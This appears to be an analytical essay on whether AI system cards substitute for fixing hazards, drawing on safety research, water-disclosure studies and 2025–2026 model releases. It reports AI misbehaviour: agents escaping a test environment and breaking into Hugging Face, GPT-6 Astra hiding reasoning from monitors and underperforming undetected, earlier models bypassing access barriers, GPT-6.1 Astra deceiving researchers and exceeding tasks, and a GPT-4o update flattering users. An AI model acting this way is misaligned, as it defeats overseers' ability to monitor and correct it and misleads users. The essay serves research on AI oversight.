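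*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, summarises a scheme that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. A guard rail is physical safety work, while a report to the regulator about the guard rail is demonstrated safety work. The post criticises the scheme for leaving out most of what matters, which is helping people deal with risk. The categories are still useful for spotting when other activities have replaced physical safety work, because an organisation can do more of the other three kinds while doing none of the physical kind.

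In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed that safety professionals focused on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and found physical safety work difficult to do within their organisations. Line managers put their own objectives ahead of the professionals' advice, and the professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. An ethnography describes what people do in a few workplaces, so it can't establish whether more paperwork led to more injuries. But it does show how paperwork can replace safety work among people who care about safety, if they have the authority to write a procedure but not to stop a job.

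In a 2018 article, Rae, Provan and two colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but contribute nothing to safe operations. Clutter builds up when organisations duplicate a check, apply a rule to work it doesn't suit, or specify a task in more detail than anyone needs. It tends to stay because safety forms are easier to add than to remove. A manager who removes one may be blamed for the next accident, and has little reason to take that risk when a useless form takes up only other people's time.

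Regulators can add to the problem because a missing document is easier to spot than a weak safeguard. Comcare, Australia's federal workplace safety regulator, discussed this with Provan and Rae in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*. One question for the session was what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to influence front-line work by regulating management systems and risk assessments.

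Safety paperwork can take a lot of time away from safety work even if every document is honest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

### Warnings as legal cover

A company can also have a financial reason to warn about a problem instead of fixing it. In an invented example, an unfixed hazard would cause $10 million of damage, and the company has a 30% chance of having to pay for it. Fixing the hazard would save the company $3 million on average, so a $2 million repair is worthwhile. If a published warning cuts the chance of having to pay to 10%, the fix would save only $1 million on average, and the company would lose money by making the same repair.

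The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 contains an explicit version of this protection, known as a safe harbour. Investors generally can't sue a listed company over an inaccurate forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Congress wanted managers to talk more freely about the future, since many had stayed silent for fear of lawsuits.

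The law seems to have had that effect. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied technology and pharmaceutical companies and found that after the law passed, more of them issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that while the warnings were still voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risk factors, changed the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Legal cover therefore encouraged better warnings from the companies that most needed protection. Neither study measured whether managers acted on the risks they listed.

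The protection covers only investors' claims about forecasts, so it wouldn't stop someone from suing over an injury caused by an AI system. Courts have also rejected warnings that something might happen when the company knew it already had. Outside securities law, a written record can increase a company's legal risk by showing that it knew about a hazard. This gives the company a reason to fix the hazard, but also a reason not to write it down.

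### Drinking-water reports

The strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce harm comes from reports on American tap water. In 1996, Congress required local water systems to give their customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of federal standards. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999. The rules for distributing them depended on the system's size, so researchers used the size thresholds to compare systems with stricter and looser requirements.

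In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail customers a water quality report led large systems to reduce their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the rule, large systems had averaged about one violation every two years.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis for 46,900 systems across the country. Systems serving 500 people or fewer only had to provide a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. The researchers matched each larger system with a similar small one and compared how the two groups changed after 1998. Health violations fell by 0.023 per system per year in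 the group that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 in the other. The estimated effect of publishing is the difference between those changes:

−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039.

The systems that had to publish averaged 0.119 violations a year, so the reduction was about 33%. It appeared in the first year and lasted until the data ended in 2001. Tests that assumed the rule had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997 showed no significant effect, which suggests that the two groups' violation rates hadn't already been diverging.

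The national study also led to a different explanation for the improvement. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead had favoured political pressure, because customers can't easily switch water suppliers but can complain to local officials. They had thought it unlikely that utilities learned anything new, since utilities already had to report violations to the state. But in the national data, mailing the report had little or no consistent effect beyond publishing it, and the size of the improvement didn't vary reliably with customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues therefore thought it more likely that operators had learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes.

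## What is known about how model cards and system cards change developers' behaviour?

No published study has measured whether model cards or system cards change which hazards developers fix before release. Most research on AI documentation has examined the documents themselves, though a few small studies have looked at whether they help people notice ethical problems. Water utilities record violations of fixed standards, so researchers could compare the number of violations before and after utilities had to publish. AI developers publish no comparable count of the hazards they left unfixed.

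### What the documents contain

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, analysed 265 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and models. Most of the ethics text described risks from the model's behaviour or uses to avoid. Advice on reducing the risks was scarce and rarely concrete enough to act on. Many projects also had identical or near-identical ethics text, which developers can copy without thinking about their own model.

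*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiled 43 ethical requirements and checked ten model cards against them. All ten cards explained the quality of the model's data or test results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, but only one explained measures to make the model more robust or limit harm, and none explained how the developer protected it from outside attacks. Of the five cards taken from a pool of cards praised in earlier studies, four advised users on how to reduce risks, so even the better cards left most of the precautions to the user. These figures don't show how many hazards went unfixed, because a developer could have taken precautions without mentioning them.

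By 2026, nearly all of the most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, which anyone can download and run, had a card, but the safety sections often still lacked detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable use. The safety sections often gave a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. The paper cites earlier evidence, including Liang and colleagues (2024), that developers often leave the sections on risks and limitations underdeveloped.

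In a study of 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The differences depended mostly on which company had made the model. More people read the cards of more popular models, so this is evidence against the idea that readers push developers to write more about safety. The evidence is weak because a relationship is harder to detect when all the models are popular, and because keyword counts measure only whether a card mentions a topic.

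Developers of open-weight models also have few practical ways to monitor or correct what people do with a model after downloading it. If a card prompts a fix, the developer mostly has to make it before publishing the model for it to reach the copies people use.

System cards for the largest models contain much more evidence, but it is unevenly spread. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) extracted 74 claims from OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 and inferred 22 safety requirements that the claims seemed intended to satisfy. A single requirement, on chemical and biological capabilities, accounted for 29 of the claims, while fairness accounted for one. On emotional dependency and psychological distress, the card described plans for further research but set no measurable standard for the model.

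At least six of the 22 requirements only compared GPT-5 with earlier models, on measures such as how often it stated falsehoods or how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A model can meet a requirement like that and still be unsafe. For example, using invented figures, a developer might decide beforehand that a jailbreak must not work more than 5% of the time, then find that it worked 40% of the time on the old model and works 30% of the time on the new one. The developer could truthfully report an improvement in the card, even though the new model is still far above the 5% limit. Khuu and colleagues inferred the requirements from the card, so OpenAI may have applied stricter ones internally.

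### How long are system cards?

The length of system cards varies widely between developers. Khuu and colleagues list OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex at 31 pages, its cards for GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 60 pages each, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 at more than 200. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is numbered to page 317, making it roughly ten times as long as the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

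These counts are a poor guide to how much a developer disclosed about hazards. Anthropic's 317-page card includes a long chapter of capability results, from mathematics contests to legal work, and a chapter on the model's possible welfare. Its last two pages are mostly a list of web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one test. Anthropic's next card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has about a third less text, but it also lists fewer capability tests. A card for a minor update can also be short because an earlier card covers the same material.

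Longer cards may receive less scrutiny. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its reviewer, who reads the card for each major release, skipped parts of this one because of its length. If even regular reviewers skip pages, a developer has less reason to expect that disclosing a hazard on page 240 will embarrass it.

### Do the documents help people notice hazards?

The most relevant experiment tested datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students an ethically doubtful project, which was to help an imaginary chain of jewellery shops recognise repeat thieves on its security cameras and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 sample photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven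 randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. All 23 participants spent about 25 minutes planning the project while thinking aloud.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 22% of the time. In interviews afterwards, Boyd asked increasingly direct questions, ending with one about ethical or legal issues. All but one person eventually raised a problem, and the exception had received a datasheet but never read it. Asking people a few questions may therefore work at least as well as giving them a document.

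The datasheet also made the problem easier to notice than usual, because it stated that the photographs were mostly of white men. But Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on people's minds. That may have helped the group without datasheets and narrowed the gap.

One participant found it reassuring that a datasheet existed at all, and took it as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". Diversity statements reassured people in a similar way in Kaiser's experiments. But the same participant kept reading critically and spent more than nine minutes thinking through the ethical details, longer than anyone else. Another joked about not caring, but became uncomfortable after reading in the datasheet that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in the photographs.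 Both cases suggest that reassurance fades when people read the details.

Boyd also found weak evidence that datasheets affect decisions. Four people suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Chance alone would produce that split about 4% of the time, but this was only one of many comparisons Boyd could have made. One participant without a datasheet made a more drastic suggestion, to consider stopping the project altogether. No participant faced consequences for a delay, and any datasheet they read had been written by someone else.

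In *Evaluating approaches for developers' ethical reasoning and communication about Machine Learning models*, Nunes (2021) studied eight people who had built models as they wrote model cards. Each imagined developing a model for either loan applications or university admissions, and filled in a card while discussing it with an interviewer. Nunes then compared what they said with what they wrote.

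The developers left much of what they had noticed out of their model cards. In interviews, they repeatedly mentioned unethical choices in their own development work and the people whom the model would affect, but they never mentioned either in the cards. Of 16 passages about undesirable consequences, only two were in the cards. One developer said he could "be a little unethical and ask for the address" of loan applicants. In his card, he warned that a company might use addresses to turn people down, but didn't say that he had doubted whether he should collect them. Another decided during the interview that using applicants' ages was unfair, yet still listed age among the model's inputs without comment.

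All eight said afterwards that the card's format hadn't forced them to leave out anything relevant, so they seem to have thought these points didn't belong there. They often wrote that a person should make the final decision, which is a sensible precaution, but one that someone else has to carry out. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but the pattern fits the idea that developers use documentation to pass responsibility to users.

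Nunes's study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the cards prompted any of these thoughts. The interviewer's questions certainly prompted some. Two later publications, *Using model cards for ethical reflection* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) and *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024), come from the same project and shouldn't count as replications. No larger experiment appears to have followed up Boyd's or Nunes's work.

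### Do the documents change what ships?

There is no direct evidence on this question. No published interview or field study has followed known hazards from the drafting of a card to the release decision. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that writing a record may change how much mitigation staff consider sufficient, but this remains unconfirmed.

System cards do describe fixes. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026), OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that more than 50 experts had helped test the model, and that the company had changed the model's training and added filters. But readers can't tell from the card whether the plan to publish it contributed to those changes, because testing could have led to them anyway.

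Scoring cards for quality can't show whether they change developers' behaviour, because a score measures the text and not what the developer did about the hazards. Suppose two developers each find ten hazards and carefully describe the ones they don't fix. The first fixes eight and the second fixes two. A scoring scheme that rewards detailed accounts of hazards would rate the second developer's card at least as highly as the first's, although the second developer's model has four times as many unfixed hazards.

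Scorers also don't know how many hazards a developer found. The developers in Nunes's study left some of their concerns out of their cards, and a company facing legal risk and a launch deadline has stronger reasons to do the same. A developer that omits its most embarrassing hazards may appear to have fixed a larger share of what it found than one that lists everything.

Even a strong correlation between good cards and safe models would be hard to interpret. Careful companies probably write better cards and also fix more hazards, so the two would be correlated even if the cards had no effect. For the same reason, publishing cards could lead companies to deploy riskier models even if the companies with the best cards also had the safest models.

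A researcher with access to internal records could note when staff found each hazard, when they first described it in a draft of the card, when they fixed it, and who decided to leave it if they didn't. Interviews could show whether people mentioned the card when arguing for or against a delay. The dates alone wouldn't prove much, because a worrying test result can prompt both a new paragraph in the card and a fix. But if managers repeatedly dropped planned fixes soon after staff documented the hazards, and gave the documentation as their reason, that would be the first direct sign that documentation was substituting for fixes.

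The drinking-water research suggests another method, comparing developers on either side of a legal threshold. As Chae and colleagues note, disclosure duties in the European Union apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the threshold in California is 10²⁶. But few companies train models near either threshold, and a company can choose which side to be on. Researchers would also need an independent count of hazards in the models on both sides.

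### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the question more directly by recruiting people who work on AI releases and giving them all the same finding, for example that a coding model sometimes deletes files without permission. Researchers would randomly assign each person to write a section about the hazard for a public system card, write an equally long internal note about it, or write nothing. Everyone would then choose whether to release the model now, delay it or fix the hazard first.

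Comparing the group that writes a public card with the group that writes an internal note shows the effect of publication, and comparing the internal-note group with a third group that doesn't record the hazard shows the effect of recording it. The third group should spend the same time on a neutral task, such as writing installation instructions, so that the groups don't differ in how tired or rushed they are.

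The choice also needs to have financial consequences. Participants could earn a bonus for releasing on time, while each unfixed release would carry a known chance of taking money from a charity. The researchers would have to publish the public cards under the participants' names as promised, because participants who doubted the promise wouldn't expect any scrutiny.

The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

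*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.11, the average licensing effect in Ferguson's data excluding the foot-in-the-door experiments, requires about 1,300 people per group, or 3,900 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.51, Rotella's corrected estimate for people under direct observation, requires about 61 per group, or 183 in total. An ordinary research project could test for the larger effect, but most researchers could not recruit enough AI practitioners to test for the smaller one.

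These figures assume a graded outcome, such as a rating of how strongly someone favours releasing now. A yes-or-no choice contains less information, so it requires larger groups. If 30% of the comparison group would release without a fix, detecting the same effects would require about 2,200 and 96 people per group. Researchers could collect both the choice and the rating. Testing all three pairs of groups would require a stricter significance threshold, which would raise the numbers by about a third.

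| Which groups release without a fix more often? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Public card more than the other two | Publication makes people less careful, and scrutiny doesn't make up for it |
| Public card and internal note, about equally | Recording a hazard makes people less careful, and publishing it makes no further difference |
| Internal note more than the other two | Recording makes people less careful, but scrutiny offsets this |
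| Nothing written more than the other two | Recording makes people more careful |
| Internal note and nothing written, about equally | Scrutiny makes people more careful |
| No difference | The effects are absent, too small to detect or cancel out |

The first result would be the strongest support for the licensing hypothesis, but participants might also release more readily because they thought readers had been warned. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell half of the public-card group that the people at risk would read the card, and the other half that only specialists would. Participants in the second half should feel they deserve about as much credit for being candid, but have much less reason to think the people at risk were warned.

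If the internal note had the same effect as the public card, making cards confidential wouldn't help. People might feel they had dealt with the hazard once they had written it down. If people who wrote about the hazard were more careful than those who didn't, that would support the consistency explanation, or writing might just have made them think about the hazard for longer. A fourth group that discussed the hazard for the same amount of time, without recording anything, would help to tell these apart.

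A null result would rule out more in a large study than in a small one. With 61 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.36, so an estimate of zero would be consistent with effects three times as large as 0.11. With 1,300 per group, the margin shrinks to about ±0.08. A small study that found no effect could therefore rule out a large licensing effect, but couldn't establish that publication is harmless.

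The experiment would still miss much of what happens inside a company, where the card's writers and the executives who approve the release may have worked together for years. A developer could run a version of it on real, minor hazards found early in testing. Staff would write up a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest just before launch, and the developer would compare how many in each half had been fixed by the time the late write-ups began. Because both halves would eventually be published, this would test the effect of writing about hazards rather than publishing them. The study would need many releases, because hazards in one model share the same staff and deadline, and it would have to exclude any hazard too serious for its write-up to be delayed at random.

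## What do recent AI releases show?

Without an experiment, the closest evidence comes from individual releases. The table sorts the best-known releases by whether the developer had published a detailed account of the model's hazards by launch and whether it released the model generally, restricted access to it or held it back.

| | Released | Restricted | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed card by launch | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026); GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026); GPT-6.2 (OpenAI, November 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026); GPT-5.6 preview (OpenAI, June 2026) | None |
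| Late, brief or no documentation | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025); GPT-4o update (OpenAI, April 2025); Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | None | Open-weight model (OpenAI, July 2025); GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026); new frontier models (Anthropic, November 2026) |

No model in the table had a detailed card and was then held back, mainly because developers publish a card when they release a model. Documentation and release will therefore occur together even if documentation does not influence the decision to release.

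### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra has the fullest public record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

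On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, where it also wrote that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later.

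In those four weeks, OpenAI did a lot to address the cybersecurity hazard. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI runs other filters on top of the model's own refusals, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed in practice. The company also made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered risky, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It added automatic monitoring that can stop Astra when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

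A second hazard OpenAI left unresolved was Astra's ability to evade its monitors. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to underperform on tests, it could also do so undetected. The launch-day card had almost 30 pages on monitoring, more than on the model's alignment.

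OpenAI's new monitoring system checks both Astra's written reasoning and its actions, so a model that can keep signs of wrongdoing out of its reasoning weakens one of the safeguards against unauthorised hacking. OpenAI responded that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and otherwise behaved better than Sol. In one set of workplace tests, where the models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, Sol attacked off-limits parts of the test system in 55% of runs and Astra never did.

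This is a reasonable argument, but good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when the model can hide bad behaviour. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat to the card that seeing no failures in its tests didn't establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's shorter documents gave the monitoring problem less attention. *Path to Astra* presented chain-of-thought monitoring as a second layer of protection but didn't mention that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported the decline in monitorability as the fifth of seven points. Reporters still noticed the decline, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put it in the headline. OpenAI may have ordered the points this way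 to improve its image, or because it believed the good news mattered more.

On 29 September, OpenAI extended the card with an appendix on "dots", a new product of always-on agents that run on Astra. The card's change log up to that date lists no new monitorability results, though OpenAI may still have made progress on the problem. A launch that reuses an existing card is a good place to look for licensing, because the developer has already disclosed the hazard and may feel less need to reconsider it.

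### The missing loss-of-control rating

The main complaint about Astra's documentation was that it lacked a rating. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers four kinds of risk, including "loss of control", where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sorts models into three tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are. OpenAI committed to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and to publishing details of its assessments when it launches a model.

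The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, pointed out on 14 September that OpenAI hadn't published a tier for any model since then, including GPT-5.6 and Astra. It accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied. The company also pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the basis of its approach.

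The missing tier hardly matters for cybersecurity, because the framework defines tier 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for "Critical", and readers can infer from this that Astra belongs there. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control as a whole, so readers can't work out Astra's tier for loss of control the same way.

The evidence in the card makes the missing tier rating more important. A model in tier 2 for loss of control does work broadly equivalent to a human expert's and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that Astra could "sometimes" evade its monitors. Whether Astra was in tier 2 therefore depends partly on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so reliably, and OpenAI would have had to decide that to publish a rating.

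The framework's wording gives OpenAI two defences. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and it promises to publish details of assessments but not specifically the tier. The Midas Project's reading is still more natural, because the tier is the result that the assessment is supposed to produce. Forlini reports that each tier commits OpenAI to different mitigations, but the framework says only that OpenAI tailors its measures to a model's capabilities. OpenAI therefore might not have had to make a particular fix even if it had published the tier.

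OpenAI published a great deal about how Astra behaves when it could escape oversight, but it did not publish a rating of those findings against a threshold it had set in advance. That omission is a gap in the documentation, so it is poor evidence that documentation licensed the release.

### When a card explains why a safeguard isn't needed

In an earlier OpenAI release, documentation came closer to replacing mitigation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards that the company hadn't applied. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to the safety report, a model needs the extra safeguards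 only if it can also work independently for long periods, and OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't.

Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Fortune reported that the group also argued OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

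The document described a hazard and also gave the interpretation under which OpenAI didn't have to do more about it. OpenAI then cited the published system card as the place where it had detailed its full testing and governance process. Documentation substituted for safeguards if the framework did require them and OpenAI would have applied them had it been unable to explain itself in the report. If OpenAI had always read the rule this way, the report only recorded an existing decision. Dated drafts could settle this by showing whether staff had planned the safeguards, and whether the new interpretation appeared before or after someone realised how long the safeguards would take.

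### Models that developers restricted or held back

In April 2026, Anthropic published a long, detailed system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a limited group of organisations access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity work. It considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. If publishing the card made Anthropic more willing to take risks, the effect wasn't large enough to lead to a general release. But a restricted launch also has commercial advantages, since it attracts attention and limits demand for scarce computing power, so the restriction doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision came down to caution.

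In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the US government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had requested the restriction. The government was worried about cybersecurity, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), and the general release followed in July. Counting the restriction as OpenAI's own caution would make its safety process look stricter than it was.

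OpenAI has also held models back voluntarily. In July 2025, it indefinitely postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman stressed that the company couldn't retract the model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI released the model the following month. A year later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it described pausing staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. It used the failures to write new tests and improve the model. OpenAI paused access before it published anything about these failures, so the publication can't have licensed the pause.

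The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

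OpenAI made this decision 25 days after publishing a candid card for the previous Astra. If that candour had built up moral credits, the company should have been more willing to release the next model with a known flaw, but it was less willing. This counts only slightly against licensing, because OpenAI had other strong reasons to be careful, or to look careful. It had paused its most advanced training and had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It was also due at a White House event on AI the next day. But the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is a mild reason to doubt that the company held the model back for publicity.

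Outside researchers mostly welcomed the decision but couldn't check it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the company hadn't released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI had thus published far more about the hazards of the model it released than about the model it held back.

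Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that its Astra version was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both AI self-improvement and biological and chemical risks. A researcher could check whether the halt led to a fix by testing GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and on new ones that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix its cause.

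Anthropic slowed down later than OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model, though Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The release pause targets a specific hazard and has a condition for ending, which makes it easier to check than a general promise of caution, but Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough.

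### Releases with little or late documentation

Developers have also released models with known or suspected problems without a detailed safety document to license the release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it wrote that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. None of the tests it used to decide on launches specifically measured flattery.

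OpenAI didn't write a system card for the update, so a card can't explain why it overrode the testers. It more likely did so because the trial results were positive. The testers' doubts were also vague, while the case for launching was supported by numbers. If OpenAI had been required to write down the doubts and answer them, it might have found them harder to ignore. It said afterwards that it would let concerns like these block a launch even without precise measurements.

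Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Critics replied that the public was already using the model and that the first card, at six pages, included too little about dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Before then, safety researchers at competing companies had criticised xAI for launching the model without one.

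The public record shows that Google and xAI published safety documents late for Gemini and Grok, but not that they knowingly left hazards unfixed. They may have fixed every serious hazard before launch and been slow to write it up. The two cases are therefore evidence about transparency, but they are of little use for comparing how many hazards developers fix.

### Which explanation fits?

A developer may document a hazard and release the model anyway because of licensing, competition, legal cover or an honest judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. Each explanation predicts the same public event, so the event alone can't favour any of them. In terms of probability,

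new odds = old odds × P(evidence | licensing) / P(evidence | honest judgement).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team influenced by licensing would document and release a flawed model 80% of the time, and so would a team that honestly accepts the risk. Because the two rates are equal, learning that a company did this doesn't change the odds that licensing influenced it.

A memo in which managers cancel a planned fix because the card already covers the hazard would be more informative. If such a memo exists in 30% of licensing cases and 5% of honest ones, finding it multiplies the odds of licensing by 6, which would raise a 20% probability to 60%. No such memo is public for any of the releases above, and there is no public sign that a developer dropped a mitigation after drafting a card.

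However, the lack of a public memo is almost no evidence against licensing. If outsiders would learn of only one such memo in 20, not seeing one lowers the probability of licensing from 20% to about 19.8%.

The evidence for competition is more direct. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises an Axios report from November 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. Some staff feared that new internal models were too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they don't link the pressure to a particular card or a cancelled fix. But unlike licensing by a published card, competition can explain why companies release models before the documentation is ready. If competition is the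 main cause, developers are likely to drop fixes when a rival's launch is close, and to do so as often for hazards they plan to publish as for those they plan to keep private.

Legal cover probably explains part of what goes into the cards. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the GPT-6.2 card, that a lot of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong". That may explain why cards are long, but not why hazards go unfixed. The missing loss-of-control tiers count against a simple version of the theory, because a company that wanted protection under California's law would have filled them in. But a more cautious lawyer might have left them out, since a company that gives its model a high rating then has to show that it responded properly. Finding that lawyers had replaced a planned fix with a warning would support the legal-cover theory.

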